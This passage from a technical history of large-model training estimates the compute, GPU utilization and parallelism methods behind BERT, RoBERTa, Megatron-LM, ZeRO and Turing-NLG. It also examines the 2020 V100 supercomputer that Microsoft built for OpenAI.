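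DeepSpeed attributed its lead over Nvidia to "improved software efficiency", but it also trained on less text. According to DeepSpeed's *BERT Pre-training*, a tutorial for reproducing the record, the run used 403 million passages of 128 tokens and 18 to 22 million of 512. That is 61 to 63 billion tokens, about 27 percent fewer than in Nvidia's run. At the single-GPU speeds of 272 short passages or 52 long ones per second, training should take about 21.6 GPU-days. DeepSpeed's run on one 16-GPU server took 33 hours and 13 minutes, or 22.1 GPU-days, which suggests that these counts are right.

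On 1,024 GPUs, Nvidia took 67 minutes, 52 percent longer than DeepSpeed. Each of DeepSpeed's GPUs processed only about 10 percent more tokens per second than Nvidia's, and the rest of the gap came from DeepSpeed training on fewer tokens. On 256 GPUs, the difference in speed per GPU was about 19 percent. DeepSpeed's GPUs also had a slightly lower peak speed.

Training on fewer tokens can be an improvement if the resulting model is just as good. The DeepSpeed team moved a rescaling step to a different point in each layer, and credits this with stabilizing training at large batch sizes and making BERT learn faster. But its target was an F1 score of 90.5 on SQuAD, while Nvidia reported 91.5 for BERT trained with its version of LAMB. Nvidia might also have finished sooner if it had accepted a lower score.

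DeepSpeed's run took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which implies a utilization of about 37 percent on 1,024 GPUs and 53 percent on a single server. Fused kernels speed up computation but not the network, so the time spent waiting for other servers became a larger share of the total.

### RoBERTa and "approximately one day"

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) asked whether BERT's successors were better designed or had simply trained for longer. They kept BERT-Large's architecture but used a larger vocabulary, which brought the model to 355 million parameters. They dropped BERT's second training task, judging whether two pieces of text belonged together. They also chose new tokens to hide each time a passage came up and used full-length passages throughout. Their batches held about 8,000 passages, and a tuned version of Adam still worked at that size. They trained in mixed precision on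 DGX-1 servers, which hold eight V100s each.

The best-known training time for RoBERTa, "approximately one day" on 1,024 V100s, is for a shorter run than the one that produced its famous results. The paper gives this figure directly after describing a run of 100,000 steps on the same kind of text as BERT's. It then describes adding more text and, after that, extending training to 300,000 and 500,000 steps, but gives no training time for these later runs. The rest of the paper evaluates the model trained for 500,000 steps.

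VentureBeat, reporting on the paper, wrote that training RoBERTa took roughly one day on 1,024 V100s, but *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) lists the training time as not available.

If a batch held 8,192 passages of 512 tokens, 100,000 steps processed 419 billion tokens, and the operation count is

6 × (3.55 × 10^8) × (4.19 × 10^11) = 8.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

At peak, 1,024 V100s would perform 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a day, so utilization was about 8 percent. Dividing the operation count for 500,000 steps by that one-day peak gives 40 percent.

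Forty percent utilization would require every GPU to average about 50 TFLOP/s, including the time spent communicating. DeepSpeed reached 53 TFLOP/s with passages of this length almost a year later, on a single GPU with custom kernels. That makes 40 percent unlikely, although it is closer to what other teams achieved. Speed doesn't rule out a run of 300,000 steps, which would need 24 percent utilization, so the argument against it depends on the order of the text.

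The 8 percent utilization is low, and Liu and colleagues do not explain it. Each GPU received only eight passages per step, so it had little to compute between exchanges with the others. The run may also have taken less than the reported "approximately one day." RoBERTa's shortest run used 1,024 GPU-days, 19 times as many as Nvidia's 53-minute run, for about five times the arithmetic. Assuming a standard 30 percent utilization for those GPU-days would overstate the compute almost fourfold.

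At the same pace, 500,000 steps would have taken five days, or about 5,100 GPU-days. The extra training improved results on a harder version of SQuAD. BERT-Large had an F1 score of 81.8, while RoBERTa scored 87.3 after 100,000 steps on text similar to BERT's and 89.4 after 500,000 steps on ten times as much text.

### Combining figures from different recipes

All of these runs trained networks of nearly the same size but processed different numbers of tokens, so combining the GPU-days from one with the FLOP from another gives the wrong utilization. Brown and colleagues estimate BERT-Large's training compute at 5.33 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming 355 million parameters and 250 billion tokens. That is nearly three times as many tokens as Nvidia processed and about four times as many as DeepSpeed did. The table compares the utilization based on each run's own tokens with the utilization based on Brown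 and colleagues' total.

| Run | V100s | Time | GPU-days | Utilization from the run's own tokens | Utilization from 5.33 × 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, one server | 16 | 2.8 days | 45 | 36% (if the recipe was the same) | 110% |
| Nvidia, August 2019 | 1,472 | 53 min | 54 | 28% | 87% |
| Nvidia, later record | 1,472 | 47 min | 48 | 32% | 98% |
| DeepSpeed, one server | 16 | 33 h 13 min | 22 | 53% | 223% |
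| DeepSpeed, May 2020 | 1,024 | 44 min | 31 | 37% | 158% |

The same thing happens with RoBERTa, which Epoch AI lists at 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP and 1,024 chips. Doing that much computation in a single day would require 77 percent utilization.

A utilization near or above 100 percent is clearly wrong, but smaller mismatches are harder to notice. Dividing the 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP of Google's original run by the most Nvidia's cluster could do in 53 minutes gives 44 percent. That is believable for a well-tuned cluster, but it is more than one and a half times the 28 percent Nvidia achieved.

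## 2019 to early 2020: splitting larger models across V100s in Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG

BERT-Large fits on a single V100, so a cluster can train it by giving every GPU a full copy. A model the size of GPT-2 doesn't fit because, although its 1.5 billion parameters take up only 3 GB as 16-bit numbers, training them requires at least 24 GB before counting activations. Nvidia and Microsoft solved this problem in different ways, and Microsoft combined the two methods to train Turing-NLG, the largest published language model of early 2020.

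### Sixteen bytes per parameter

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) adds up what a GPU has to store for each parameter in mixed-precision training with Adam. The gradients in the table are the raw corrections from the backward pass, before Adam adjusts them.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Parameter, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Master copy of the parameter, 32-bit | 4 |
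| Adam's average of recent gradients, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's average of their squares, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The last three items are the optimizer state, which takes up three-quarters of the memory. Megatron-LM's 8.3 billion parameters therefore need about 133 GB, slightly more than four 32 GB V100s can hold.

In slides for a March 2020 talk, Raul Puri, one of Megatron-LM's developers, gives 130 GB for the same model, with 32.5 GB each for parameters and gradients and 65 GB for the optimizer. Those proportions fit storing every value in 32 bits, with no separate master copy. That also takes 16 bytes per parameter, so mixed precision saves no memory on these three, though it halves the memory for activations.

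Two billion parameters at 16 bytes each would fill a V100's memory. In practice the limit was about 1.4 billion, because activations and temporary buffers also need space. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that for a model of GPT-2's size, the activations for 32 passages of about a thousand tokens each take up 60 GB, or 8 GB with activation checkpointing. Free memory can also be split into pieces too small to use, and in extreme cases their runs failed with more than 30 percent of the memory still free.

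### Splitting a layer across GPUs

Megatron-LM uses tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices inside each layer. A Transformer layer has an attention block, followed by a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. The feed-forward block is the simpler one to split. It computes

Y = GeLU(XA), then Z = YB

where X holds one row of numbers per token and A and B are matrices of parameters. GeLU is a curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. In the 8.3-billion-parameter model, A turns each token's 3,072 numbers into 12,288, and B turns them back into 3,072.

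Two GPUs could share this work by splitting A by rows, so that each GPU handles half of every token's input numbers. Each would then have only a partial sum for every number in XA, so the GPUs would have to stop and communicate in the middle of the block to add these sums before applying GeLU. If the partial sums for one number were 3 and −2, the correct result would be GeLU(1) = 0.84, but applying GeLU to each sum and then adding would give 2.95.

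Shoeybi and colleagues cut A by columns instead. Each GPU receives all of X and computes half of the columns of XA in full, so it can apply GeLU without waiting for the other:

Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) and Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂).

They cut B by rows, so that each GPU holds exactly the rows that multiply its own half of Y. One GPU computes Y₁B₁, the other computes Y₂B₂, and the block's output is the sum:

Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂.

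Only this sum requires communication. The GPUs compute it with an all-reduce, which adds their partial results and leaves the total on every GPU. With eight GPUs, each holds 1,536 columns of A and the matching 1,536 rows of B.

The attention block is already divided into heads, which compare tokens independently. The 8.3-billion-parameter model has 24 heads in each layer, so each of the eight GPUs handles three. A final matrix combines the heads' results. Shoeybi and colleagues split that matrix by rows, as they did B, and a second all-reduce adds up the GPUs' partial results.

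The backward pass needs two more all-reduces per layer. Each GPU used all of X but only some of the columns of A, so it can calculate only part of how the error depends on X. An all-reduce at the start of each block adds the parts together. Activation checkpointing repeats the forward pass and its two all-reduces, which makes six per layer, or 432 for the model's 72 layers.

Some steps between the blocks, such as normalization, take so little arithmetic that every GPU repeats them. This is faster than having one GPU compute the result and send it to the others.

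The output step needed more care because it scores every token in the vocabulary. Shoeybi and colleagues padded the vocabulary from 50,257 to 51,200 entries so that it would divide evenly among eight GPUs, with 6,400 entries each. The GPUs computed the error from their own shares of the scores, so they exchanged only about one number per token of text, instead of the 51,200 needed to collect all the scores in one place.

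Google's Mesh-TensorFlow had already split matrices across devices, but developers had to rewrite their models in a special language to use it. Shoeybi and colleagues added a few communication steps to ordinary PyTorch code, which made the method easy for others to adopt.

### Eight GPUs per copy, 64 copies

With four-way splitting, each GPU would have needed 33 GB for parameters, gradients and optimizer state, just over its memory limit. Eight-way splitting reduced this to about 17 GB and left room for activations. Each 16-GPU server could then hold two copies of the model, so 32 servers could hold 64. Each copy processed eight of the 512 passages in a batch. After the backward pass, the 64 GPUs that held the same eighth of the model combined their gradients.

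Tensor parallelism sends far more data than data parallelism, so it belongs on the faster links. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, give the amount each GPU exchanges per layer. With recomputed activations included, it is

12 × b × s × h × (t − 1)/t

numbers, where b is the number of passages, s their length, h the model's width and t the number of GPUs sharing a layer. For eight passages of 1,024 tokens, this is 264 million numbers per layer, or about 38 GB per training step for the whole model. Combining the gradients takes only about 4 GB per GPU, since each GPU holds a billion 16-bit gradients and an all-reduce moves them roughly twice.

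A training step took 2.65 seconds. If the eight GPUs sharing a copy of the model had all been in different servers, each would have had about 6 GB/s of bandwidth, and exchanging its 38 GB of data for tensor parallelism would alone have taken about six seconds per step. Inside a server, the same exchange takes a fraction of a second. Tensor parallelism also requires a GPU to wait for the result of each all-reduce before it can go on to the next block, whereas it combines gradients only once per step.

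Shoeybi and colleagues measured the speed per GPU against a single GPU training a 1.2-billion-parameter model. It fell to 77 percent of that baseline when they split an 8.3-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs, and only a little further, to 74 percent, when they added copies of the split model to fill 512 GPUs.

Narayanan and colleagues recommend using tensor parallelism only up to the number of GPUs in a server. If a model is still too large, pipeline parallelism can spread its layers over several servers. Each server passes its results to the next, which takes much less communication than tensor parallelism. But servers sit idle at the start and end of each batch, while the pipeline fills and drains. To reduce this idle time, developers divide the batch into smaller pieces and feed them in one after another. With p stages and m pieces, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the working time.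 For eight stages, that is about 88 percent with eight pieces and 11 percent with 64.

### The 8.3-billion-parameter run

Shoeybi and colleagues trained the model on 174 GB of text from Wikipedia, news sites and other web pages. They report up to 15.1 PFLOP/s on 512 V100s, or 29.5 TFLOP/s per GPU. That is 76 percent of the 39 TFLOP/s they measured on a single GPU, and about 23 percent of the chip's peak in a DGX-2H. The single GPU reached 30 percent of its peak, so communication between GPUs did not cause most of the unused capacity.

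The 76 percent figure comes from the paper's abstract, and the 74 percent figure above comes from its scaling test, which used a version of the model with 32 attention heads instead of the trained model's 24. Nvidia's 2019 post about the project, *MegatronLM*, says more heads slightly reduce efficiency, which may explain the difference.

One pass through the text took 68,507 steps and 2.10 days. At that rate, the full run of 300,000 steps took 9.2 days, or about 4,710 GPU-days. A 2019 version of the paper also gives 9.2 days, and a total of 12 zettaFLOP, or 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That total is evidently the speed multiplied by the time, because 15.1 PFLOP/s for 9.2 days gives the same number.

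The operation count is lower. The run processed 512 × 1,024 × 300,000 tokens, or 157 billion, which gives

6 × (8.3 × 10^9) × (1.57 × 10^11) = 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP,

or 91 petaflop/s-days. Nvidia's total is about 53 percent higher.

Most of the gap comes from recomputed activations. Counting 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6 raises the total to 1.04 × 10^22 FLOP. Narayanan and colleagues give a more detailed formula for the operations in one step,

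96 × B × s × l × h² × (1 + s/6h + V/16lh),

where B is the batch size, l the number of layers and V the size of the vocabulary. The first part is the same 8 operations for each of the roughly 12lh² parameters in the layers. The terms in parentheses add attention and the output step. For this run the formula gives 1.10 × 10^22 FLOP.

Nvidia's total is still 9 percent higher. The paper reports "up to" 15.1 PFLOP/s, so the run's average may have been lower. An average of 13.8 PFLOP/s would account for the difference. Narayanan and colleagues also call their formula a lower bound, though they expect it to be close.

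A later Nvidia post, *MegatronLM's Supercharged V1.0*, supports the explanation that the company's speeds include recomputation. It reports that improved software raised the single-GPU speed by 60 percent, to 62.4 TFLOP/s, or 48 percent of peak, and that one step with eight passages took 1.288 seconds. If the passages had 1,024 tokens as before, counting 8 operations per parameter per token, which includes recomputation, gives 61 TFLOP/s, close to the reported speed. Counting only 6, which leaves recomputation out, gives 46 TFLOP/s.

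Model utilization excludes repeated arithmetic, so by this measure the original single-GPU speed was closer to 22 percent of peak than 30, and the full 8.3-billion-parameter run reached about 15 percent. Multiplying 4,710 GPU-days by the usual 125 TFLOP/s peak and 30 percent utilization gives 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly twice the operation count.

The new software also helped when several GPUs shared a model. With an 8.7-billion-parameter model split across eight GPUs, each GPU ran at 79.6 percent of the single-GPU speed, or about 50 TFLOP/s, compared with 30 before. If spreading the work across servers had still reduced speed by the same proportion, the 9.2-day run would have taken between five and six days.

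Nvidia trained other models with the same code. The table shows the same calculations for them and compares every run with the DGX-2H's peak of 131 TFLOP/s per GPU.

| Model | V100s | Days | GPU-days | FLOP (6ND) | Model utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 355 million | 64 | 3.8 | 241 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 12% |
| GPT-2 style, 2.5 billion | 128 | 9.9 | 1,270 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 16% |
| GPT-2 style, 8.3 billion | 512 | 9.2 | 4,710 | 7.8 × 10^21 | 15% |
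| BERT style, 3.9 billion | 512 | 25 | 12,800 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 17% |

The last row is less certain than the others. The 25 days and 2 million steps come from the March 2020 slides, and the token count assumes passages of 512 tokens. The resulting utilization is close to that of the other large runs, which suggests the assumption is right. If so, the 3.9-billion-parameter model used about three times as much compute as the better-known 8.3-billion-parameter one, because it processed nearly seven times as many tokens.

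The larger GPT-2-style models predicted text better. On WikiText-103, a test made from Wikipedia articles, the three models had perplexities of 19.3, 12.8 and 10.8, from smallest to largest. The previous record was 15.8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Earlier researchers had found that BERT got worse when they made it much bigger than BERT-Large. Shoeybi and colleagues fixed this by moving the normalization step within each layer.

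### How ZeRO divides the memory

Megatron-LM's 64 copies of the model also meant 64 copies of the optimizer state, which was wasteful because every copy made the same corrections to the same parameters. ZeRO, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer in Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, still divides the text as in data parallelism but removes the duplicates. Developers can apply it in stages, each saving more memory.

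The simplest stage divides the optimizer state. If 64 GPUs train together, each stores the master copy and Adam's averages for only one sixty-fourth of the parameters. At the end of a step, each GPU updates its own share and sends the new values to the others.

A GPU that updates only its own share of the parameters doesn't need to keep the other gradients. With gradient partitioning, it sends each of these to the GPU responsible for it as soon as the backward pass produces it, then frees the memory.

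Finally, ZeRO can divide the 16-bit parameters. Each GPU then stores only its share and receives the rest of each layer's parameters from the other GPUs just before it needs them. After using a layer, it discards the parameters outside its share. Each GPU still does all the arithmetic for its own passages, so the matrices stay large. Tensor parallelism instead gives each GPU smaller matrices, which it may process less efficiently.

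The table shows the memory each GPU needs when a model with N parameters is trained on n GPUs. The example, from Rajbhandari and colleagues, is a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs.

| What the GPUs divide | Bytes per parameter on each GPU | Example | Numbers exchanged per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 2N |
| Optimizer state | 4 + 12/n | 31.4 GB | 2N |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 2 + 14/n | 16.6 GB | 2N |
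| Optimizer state, gradients and parameters | 16/n | 1.9 GB | 3N |

ZeRO can divide the optimizer state and gradients among GPUs without adding communication. Ordinary data parallelism combines gradients in two steps. The GPUs first add up each portion of the gradients on one GPU, which moves N numbers, and then send the sums to every GPU, which moves another N. ZeRO keeps the first step but sends out the N updated parameters instead of the summed gradients in the second. Dividing the parameters too increases communication by 50 percent, because the GPUs have to receive them once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass.

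A trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB of memory, or 16 GB per GPU when everything is divided across 1,024 GPUs. Rajbhandari and colleagues pointed out that fitting such a model into memory would not make it practical to train. They scaled up from Nvidia's 67-minute BERT run on 1,024 V100s and estimated that training on the same amount of text would take 140 days. Since a larger model would probably need more text, they expected training to take over a year.

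When combined with tensor parallelism, ZeRO can also remove duplicate activations. GPUs that share a layer normally each save a full copy of the activations at its boundary. ZeRO divides a single copy among these GPUs and reassembles it when the backward pass needs it. For a 100-billion-parameter model split 16 ways, this reduces the saved activations from about 33 GB to 2 GB per GPU and increases communication among these GPUs by less than 10 percent.

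### Tests on 400 V100s

Rajbhandari and colleagues tested ZeRO on 25 DGX-2 servers with 400 V100s. They divided the optimizer state, gradients and saved activations across GPUs, but not the parameters. For the larger models they added Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism and kept it inside each server. Models of 8 to 100 billion parameters averaged about 15 PFLOP/s, or roughly 38 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 30 percent of peak. The largest model they ran had 170 billion parameters, nearly the size of GPT-3, but these were speed tests and they did not train it to completion.

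Without ZeRO, Megatron-LM slowed down sharply once a model no longer fit in one server. A 40-billion-parameter model split across two DGX-2 servers ran at about 5 TFLOP/s per GPU. The ZeRO paper reports that ZeRO was up to ten times faster on large models.

The slow network was only part of the reason for that tenfold difference. At 100 billion parameters, Megatron-LM had to split each layer across 128 GPUs in eight servers and had memory for a batch of only six passages. ZeRO split each layer across 16 GPUs and processed batches of 800. Larger batches keep GPUs busier, so the comparison combines the effects of less communication and more memory. It fairly tests what each system could do on this cluster, but it does not show that ZeRO does the same work ten times faster. The comparison also used Megatron-LM code from September 2019, apparently from before Nvidia's 60 percent speed-up. Faster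 code on each GPU would not have helped much where the network was the bottleneck, but it could have narrowed the gap for smaller models.

Memory also explains why doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled the training speed of a 60-billion-parameter model. With more GPUs, each one stores a smaller share of the optimizer state and gradients, which leaves memory for more passages. As the number of GPUs grew from 64 to 400, the number of passages per group of 16 GPUs rose from 16 to 64.

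The tests without tensor parallelism may have mattered more to many researchers. In them, ZeRO trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on 128 GPUs, averaging more than 40 TFLOP/s per GPU. Ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters and reached less than 20 TFLOP/s per GPU. Users did not have to modify their models, and the GPUs did not need the very fast links that tensor parallelism requires.

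Nvidia later found its own method faster than the version of ZeRO that also divides parameters. Narayanan and colleagues trained a model of GPT-3's size on A100s, the successor to the V100, keeping the total batch size fixed. Their combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism was only 6 percent faster than ZeRO on 384 GPUs, but about 70 percent faster on 768 and more than three times as fast on 1,536. Spreading a fixed batch over more GPUs leaves each with less arithmetic to do, but ZeRO still has to send every GPU all the parameters. The comparison used ZeRO without tensor parallelism, and Narayanan and colleagues say adding it could improve ZeRO's scaling.

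Developers kept using both approaches. Nvidia's *Performance*, a page of benchmarks for its current training software, lists settings for tensor parallelism and for fully sharded data parallelism, which divides the parameters as ZeRO does.

### Turing-NLG

Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* post of February 10, 2020, announced a model with 17 billion parameters, twice as many as Megatron-LM. It has 78 layers, a width of 4,256 and 28 attention heads. Microsoft copied Megatron-LM's recipe of 300,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, to make the results comparable. The model had a perplexity of 10.21 on WikiText-103, compared with Megatron-LM's 10.81.

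Microsoft trained Turing-NLG by combining Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism with ZeRO, which let it split each layer across four GPUs instead of the 16 it would otherwise have needed. Each GPU held 4.3 billion parameters, which would normally take 69 GB with their gradients and optimizer state. ZeRO reduced this to 18 GB by dividing the optimizer state among 64 copies of the model. Splitting each layer across 16 GPUs without ZeRO would have taken about 17 GB per GPU.

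According to Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, the companion post about the software, this tripled the training speed. A batch of 512 passages needed 256 GPUs, compared with 1,024 for Megatron-LM alone. Megatron-LM could not have run this exact model with 16-way splitting, because its 28 attention heads do not divide evenly among 16 GPUs.

Accounts differ on which parts of ZeRO Microsoft used to train Turing-NLG. The companion post says that training divided only the optimizer state. The May 2020 version of Rajbhandari and colleagues' paper says that the team used the system from the 400-GPU tests, which also divides gradients. The model would have fit in memory either way. The post is more likely to be right, because it appeared at the same time as the model and describes gradient partitioning as future work.

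Sources also disagree about the number of GPUs. Nvidia's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World's Largest Transformer Language Model* gives 16 DGX-2 servers, or 256 V100s, while Puri's March 2020 slides give 400 V100s and 60 days. The batch size of 512 makes 256 more likely. With four GPUs per copy of the model, 256 GPUs make 64 copies that each process eight passages, but 400 GPUs would make 100 copies, and 512 passages do not divide evenly among 100. The figure of 400 might come from the cluster in the ZeRO tests.

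Microsoft's announcement does not give the training time, energy, cost or total compute, but it includes enough detail to count operations. With 17.2 billion parameters, the more precise figure in Nvidia's slides, the count is

6 × (1.72 × 10^10) × (1.57 × 10^11) = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP,

or 188 petaflop/s-days, about twice as much as the 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM run.

Rajbhandari and colleagues report that Turing-NLG trained at a sustained 41.4 TFLOP/s per GPU, a third of the V100's peak. If that speed excludes recomputed activations, we estimate that training took about 4,500 GPU-days, or 18 days on 256 GPUs. If it includes them, as Nvidia's speeds do, the estimate is about 6,100 GPU-days, or 24 days.

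Neither estimate is close to the 60 days on 400 GPUs given in the slides. That figure amounts to 24,000 GPU-days, which implies an average of about 10 TFLOP/s per GPU even with recomputation included. The 60 days may include interruptions or earlier attempts with slower software, or the figure may be wrong. The operation count doesn't depend on the number of GPUs or the training time, so it is the safer basis for estimating Turing-NLG's compute.

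## May 2020: the supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI

Around the time Microsoft trained Turing-NLG, probably on 256 V100s, it was also building a far larger machine for OpenAI. Under a partnership announced in July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies agreed to develop supercomputers together in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Microsoft, 2019). Microsoft would also become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI had apparently trained GPT-2 on Google's TPUs only months earlier, so the deal meant changing hardware.

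Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in the company's announcement that its research needed a lot of capital for computing. Building a product to raise the money would have changed OpenAI's focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead. Brockman told the Financial Times that OpenAI expected to spend the whole $1 billion by 2025, according to VentureBeat (2020).

The new machine would have 10,000 GPUs. OpenAI's earlier projects had used hundreds at most, judging by the examples VentureBeat lists. The company used 256 P100s to train a system to play the video game Dota 2, and 896 V100s for its music generator, Jukebox. Azure's ordinary customers could rent up to 800 V100s on a single network from November 2019, according to Embedded Computing Design's *NVIDIA Announces Scalable GPU-Accelerated Supercomputer in the Microsoft Azure Cloud* (2019).

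Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that the company could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. GeekWire reported the testimony from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft. The jury rejected the suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

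### The announcement

Microsoft announced the machine in May 2020 at Build, its developer conference, and described it as a single system with more than 285,000 CPU cores, 10,000 GPUs and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Azure hosted the machine, and only OpenAI could use it. Microsoft claimed that it would place among the top five on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's publicly known supercomputers.

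A connection of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 GB/s, which the GPUs in a server share. Microsoft did not give the number of GPUs per server. If there were eight, as in Nvidia's DGX-1, each GPU had about 6 GB/s for traffic to other servers, the same as in the DGX-2H. That was good for 2020, but later that year Microsoft's *Bringing AI supercomputing to customers* introduced Azure servers with eight A100s and a connection of 1.6 terabits per second, four times as fast.

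The number of CPU cores also hints at the layout. With eight GPUs per server, the 10,000 GPUs would fill 1,250 servers, and the 285,000 cores would come to 228 per server. A server with two of AMD's largest processors of the time had only 128, so OpenAI would have had many additional servers without GPUs. It could have used these for work such as simulating games, since its Dota 2 system had needed 128,000 CPU cores. With four GPUs per server, the GPU servers could have held all the cores, at 114 each. But *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021), OpenAI's post about how it runs its clusters, mentions both CPU-only and GPU servers, so a mixture is more likely.

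### What Microsoft left out

Microsoft did not name the GPU model or publish a benchmark score. It also did not say where the machine was, what it cost or which models OpenAI had trained on it.

A Microsoft spokesperson told The Register that the company could not provide the benchmark speed and had "no information to share on types [of chips] used at the moment" (*Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer*). OpenAI had no additional details. Microsoft did not answer when TechRadar asked who had made the processors, and TechRadar could only point to a tweet from AMD that some people read as a hint (*Is AMD inside Microsoft's new OpenAI supercomputer?*).

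The announcement contained one clue that the GPUs were V100s. Microsoft wrote that Azure customers could rent the same kind of accelerators and networks that powered the supercomputer, and Azure's large GPU clusters at the time used V100s. The Register later updated its article to report, citing unnamed industry sources, that the machine had V100s and AMD's second-generation Epyc processors, known as Rome.

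Microsoft seems to have first confirmed in 2024 that the supercomputer used V100s. At that year's Build conference, Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, presented a timeline of the company's AI supercomputers that listed 10,000 V100s for May 2020. The timeline appears in *Microsoft supercomputers*, a web page that collects the company's public statements. The page also quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who at the same conference compared the size of the 2020 machine to a shark, the one that trained GPT-4 to an orca, and the newest one to a whale.

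### Testing the top-five claim

TOP500 ranks machines by their measured speed on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The V100's 64-bit peak is about 7.8 TFLOP/s, a sixteenth of its 16-bit matrix peak. For 10,000 V100s, the 64-bit peak is

10,000 × 7.8 TFLOP/s = 78,000 TFLOP/s, or 78 PFLOP/s,

and the 16-bit matrix peak is

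10,000 × 125 TFLOP/s = 1.25 million TFLOP/s, or 1,250 PFLOP/s.

Only the 64-bit figure counts toward the ranking, and a machine never reaches its full peak on Linpack. Two of the leading supercomputers used V100s, so their scores can be used to estimate what OpenAI's machine would have scored. TOP500 (2019) lists Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 4,356 servers of six V100s each, and Sierra, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 4,320 servers of four each. Dividing their scores by their GPU counts gives 5.7 TFLOP/s per GPU for Summit and 5.5 for Sierra. At those speeds, 10,000 V100s would score between 55 and 57 PFLOP/s.

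The table places that estimate among the leading machines on the list in force when Microsoft made its claim, TOP500's *November 2019* (2019).

| Machine | Measured speed (PFLOP/s) | 64-bit peak (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Summit | 148.6 | 200.8 |
| Sierra | 94.6 | 125.7 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 93.0 | 125.4 |
| Tianhe-2A | 61.4 | 100.7 |
| OpenAI's machine, if it had 10,000 V100s | 55–57 (estimated) | 78 |
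| Frontera | 23.5 | 38.7 |

The claim holds up, and fifth place is most likely. OpenAI's machine needed only 2.4 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 30 percent of peak, to beat Frontera. To pass Tianhe-2A, it would have needed 6.1 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 79 percent of peak, and Summit reached only 73 percent. Fourth place is conceivable because 285,000 Rome cores would have added roughly 10 PFLOP/s to the machine's peak.

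VentureBeat also put the machine fifth, and inferred that it could perform between 38.7 and 100.7 PFLOP/s, the theoretical peaks of Frontera and Tianhe-2A. TOP500 ranks by measured speed, so fifth place implies only a score between 23.5 and 61.4 PFLOP/s. The Register's guess of fourth or fifth place relied on peak figures too. The mistake doesn't change the ranking here, because OpenAI's machine is between the same two systems by either measure.

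The ranking does not help identify the GPUs. The P100, the V100's predecessor, has a 64-bit peak of about 5.3 TFLOP/s, and 10,000 of them would probably have ranked fifth too.

Microsoft never submitted a Linpack score for the machine. Russinovich said in 2024 that it would have been in the top five "if we'd submitted it", and the timeline marked its fifth place as unconfirmed. At 55 to 57 PFLOP/s, it would have ranked seventh at best by November 2020, when TOP500's *Highlights* (2020) listed Japan's Fugaku first, at 442 PFLOP/s, and an upgraded machine with A100s at 63.4 PFLOP/s. Microsoft was still calling OpenAI's machine comparable to the top five in late 2020.

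Linpack is also a poor measure of how fast a machine can train language models, since most of that work is 16-bit matrix multiplication. Frontera, TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A have no equivalent of the V100's Tensor Cores. Ranked by peak 16-bit speed, OpenAI's machine would probably have come third, behind Summit with 26,136 V100s and Sierra with 17,280. OpenAI also had its machine to itself, while Summit and Sierra served many scientific projects.

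### Did OpenAI train GPT-3 on it?

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper later in May 2020. Brown and colleagues write that they trained all their models using V100s on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". They do not name the cluster or give its size.

OpenAI must have finished training GPT-3 before Microsoft announced the supercomputer, but Microsoft had built the machine well before announcing it. According to GeekWire's report on Scott's testimony at the Musk trial, the machine was completed within six months of the July 2019 deal, or by about January 2020. That also explains why, in 2024 talks by the two Microsoft executives, Russinovich dated the machine to 2019 and Scott dated it to 2020.

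The paper's wording alone does not establish that GPT-3 was trained on the supercomputer, since Microsoft had other V100 clusters. Nvidia later estimated that training GPT-3 would take seven months on 512 V100s or 36 years on eight, which works out to between 105,000 and 109,000 GPU-days. At that rate, training would have taken about four and a half months on the 800 V100s that any Azure customer could rent from November 2019, so OpenAI could in principle have trained GPT-3 on an ordinary Azure cluster in time for the paper.

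An early Nvidia post, *OpenAI Presents GPT-3, a 175 Billion Parameters Language Model*, encouraged readers to connect GPT-3 with the supercomputer. It quotes the GPT-3 paper's sentence about V100s and describes the new machine almost immediately afterwards, but it doesn't explicitly state that GPT-3 ran on that machine. The post also misdates Turing-NLG's release by several months, so its exact wording doesn't deserve much weight.

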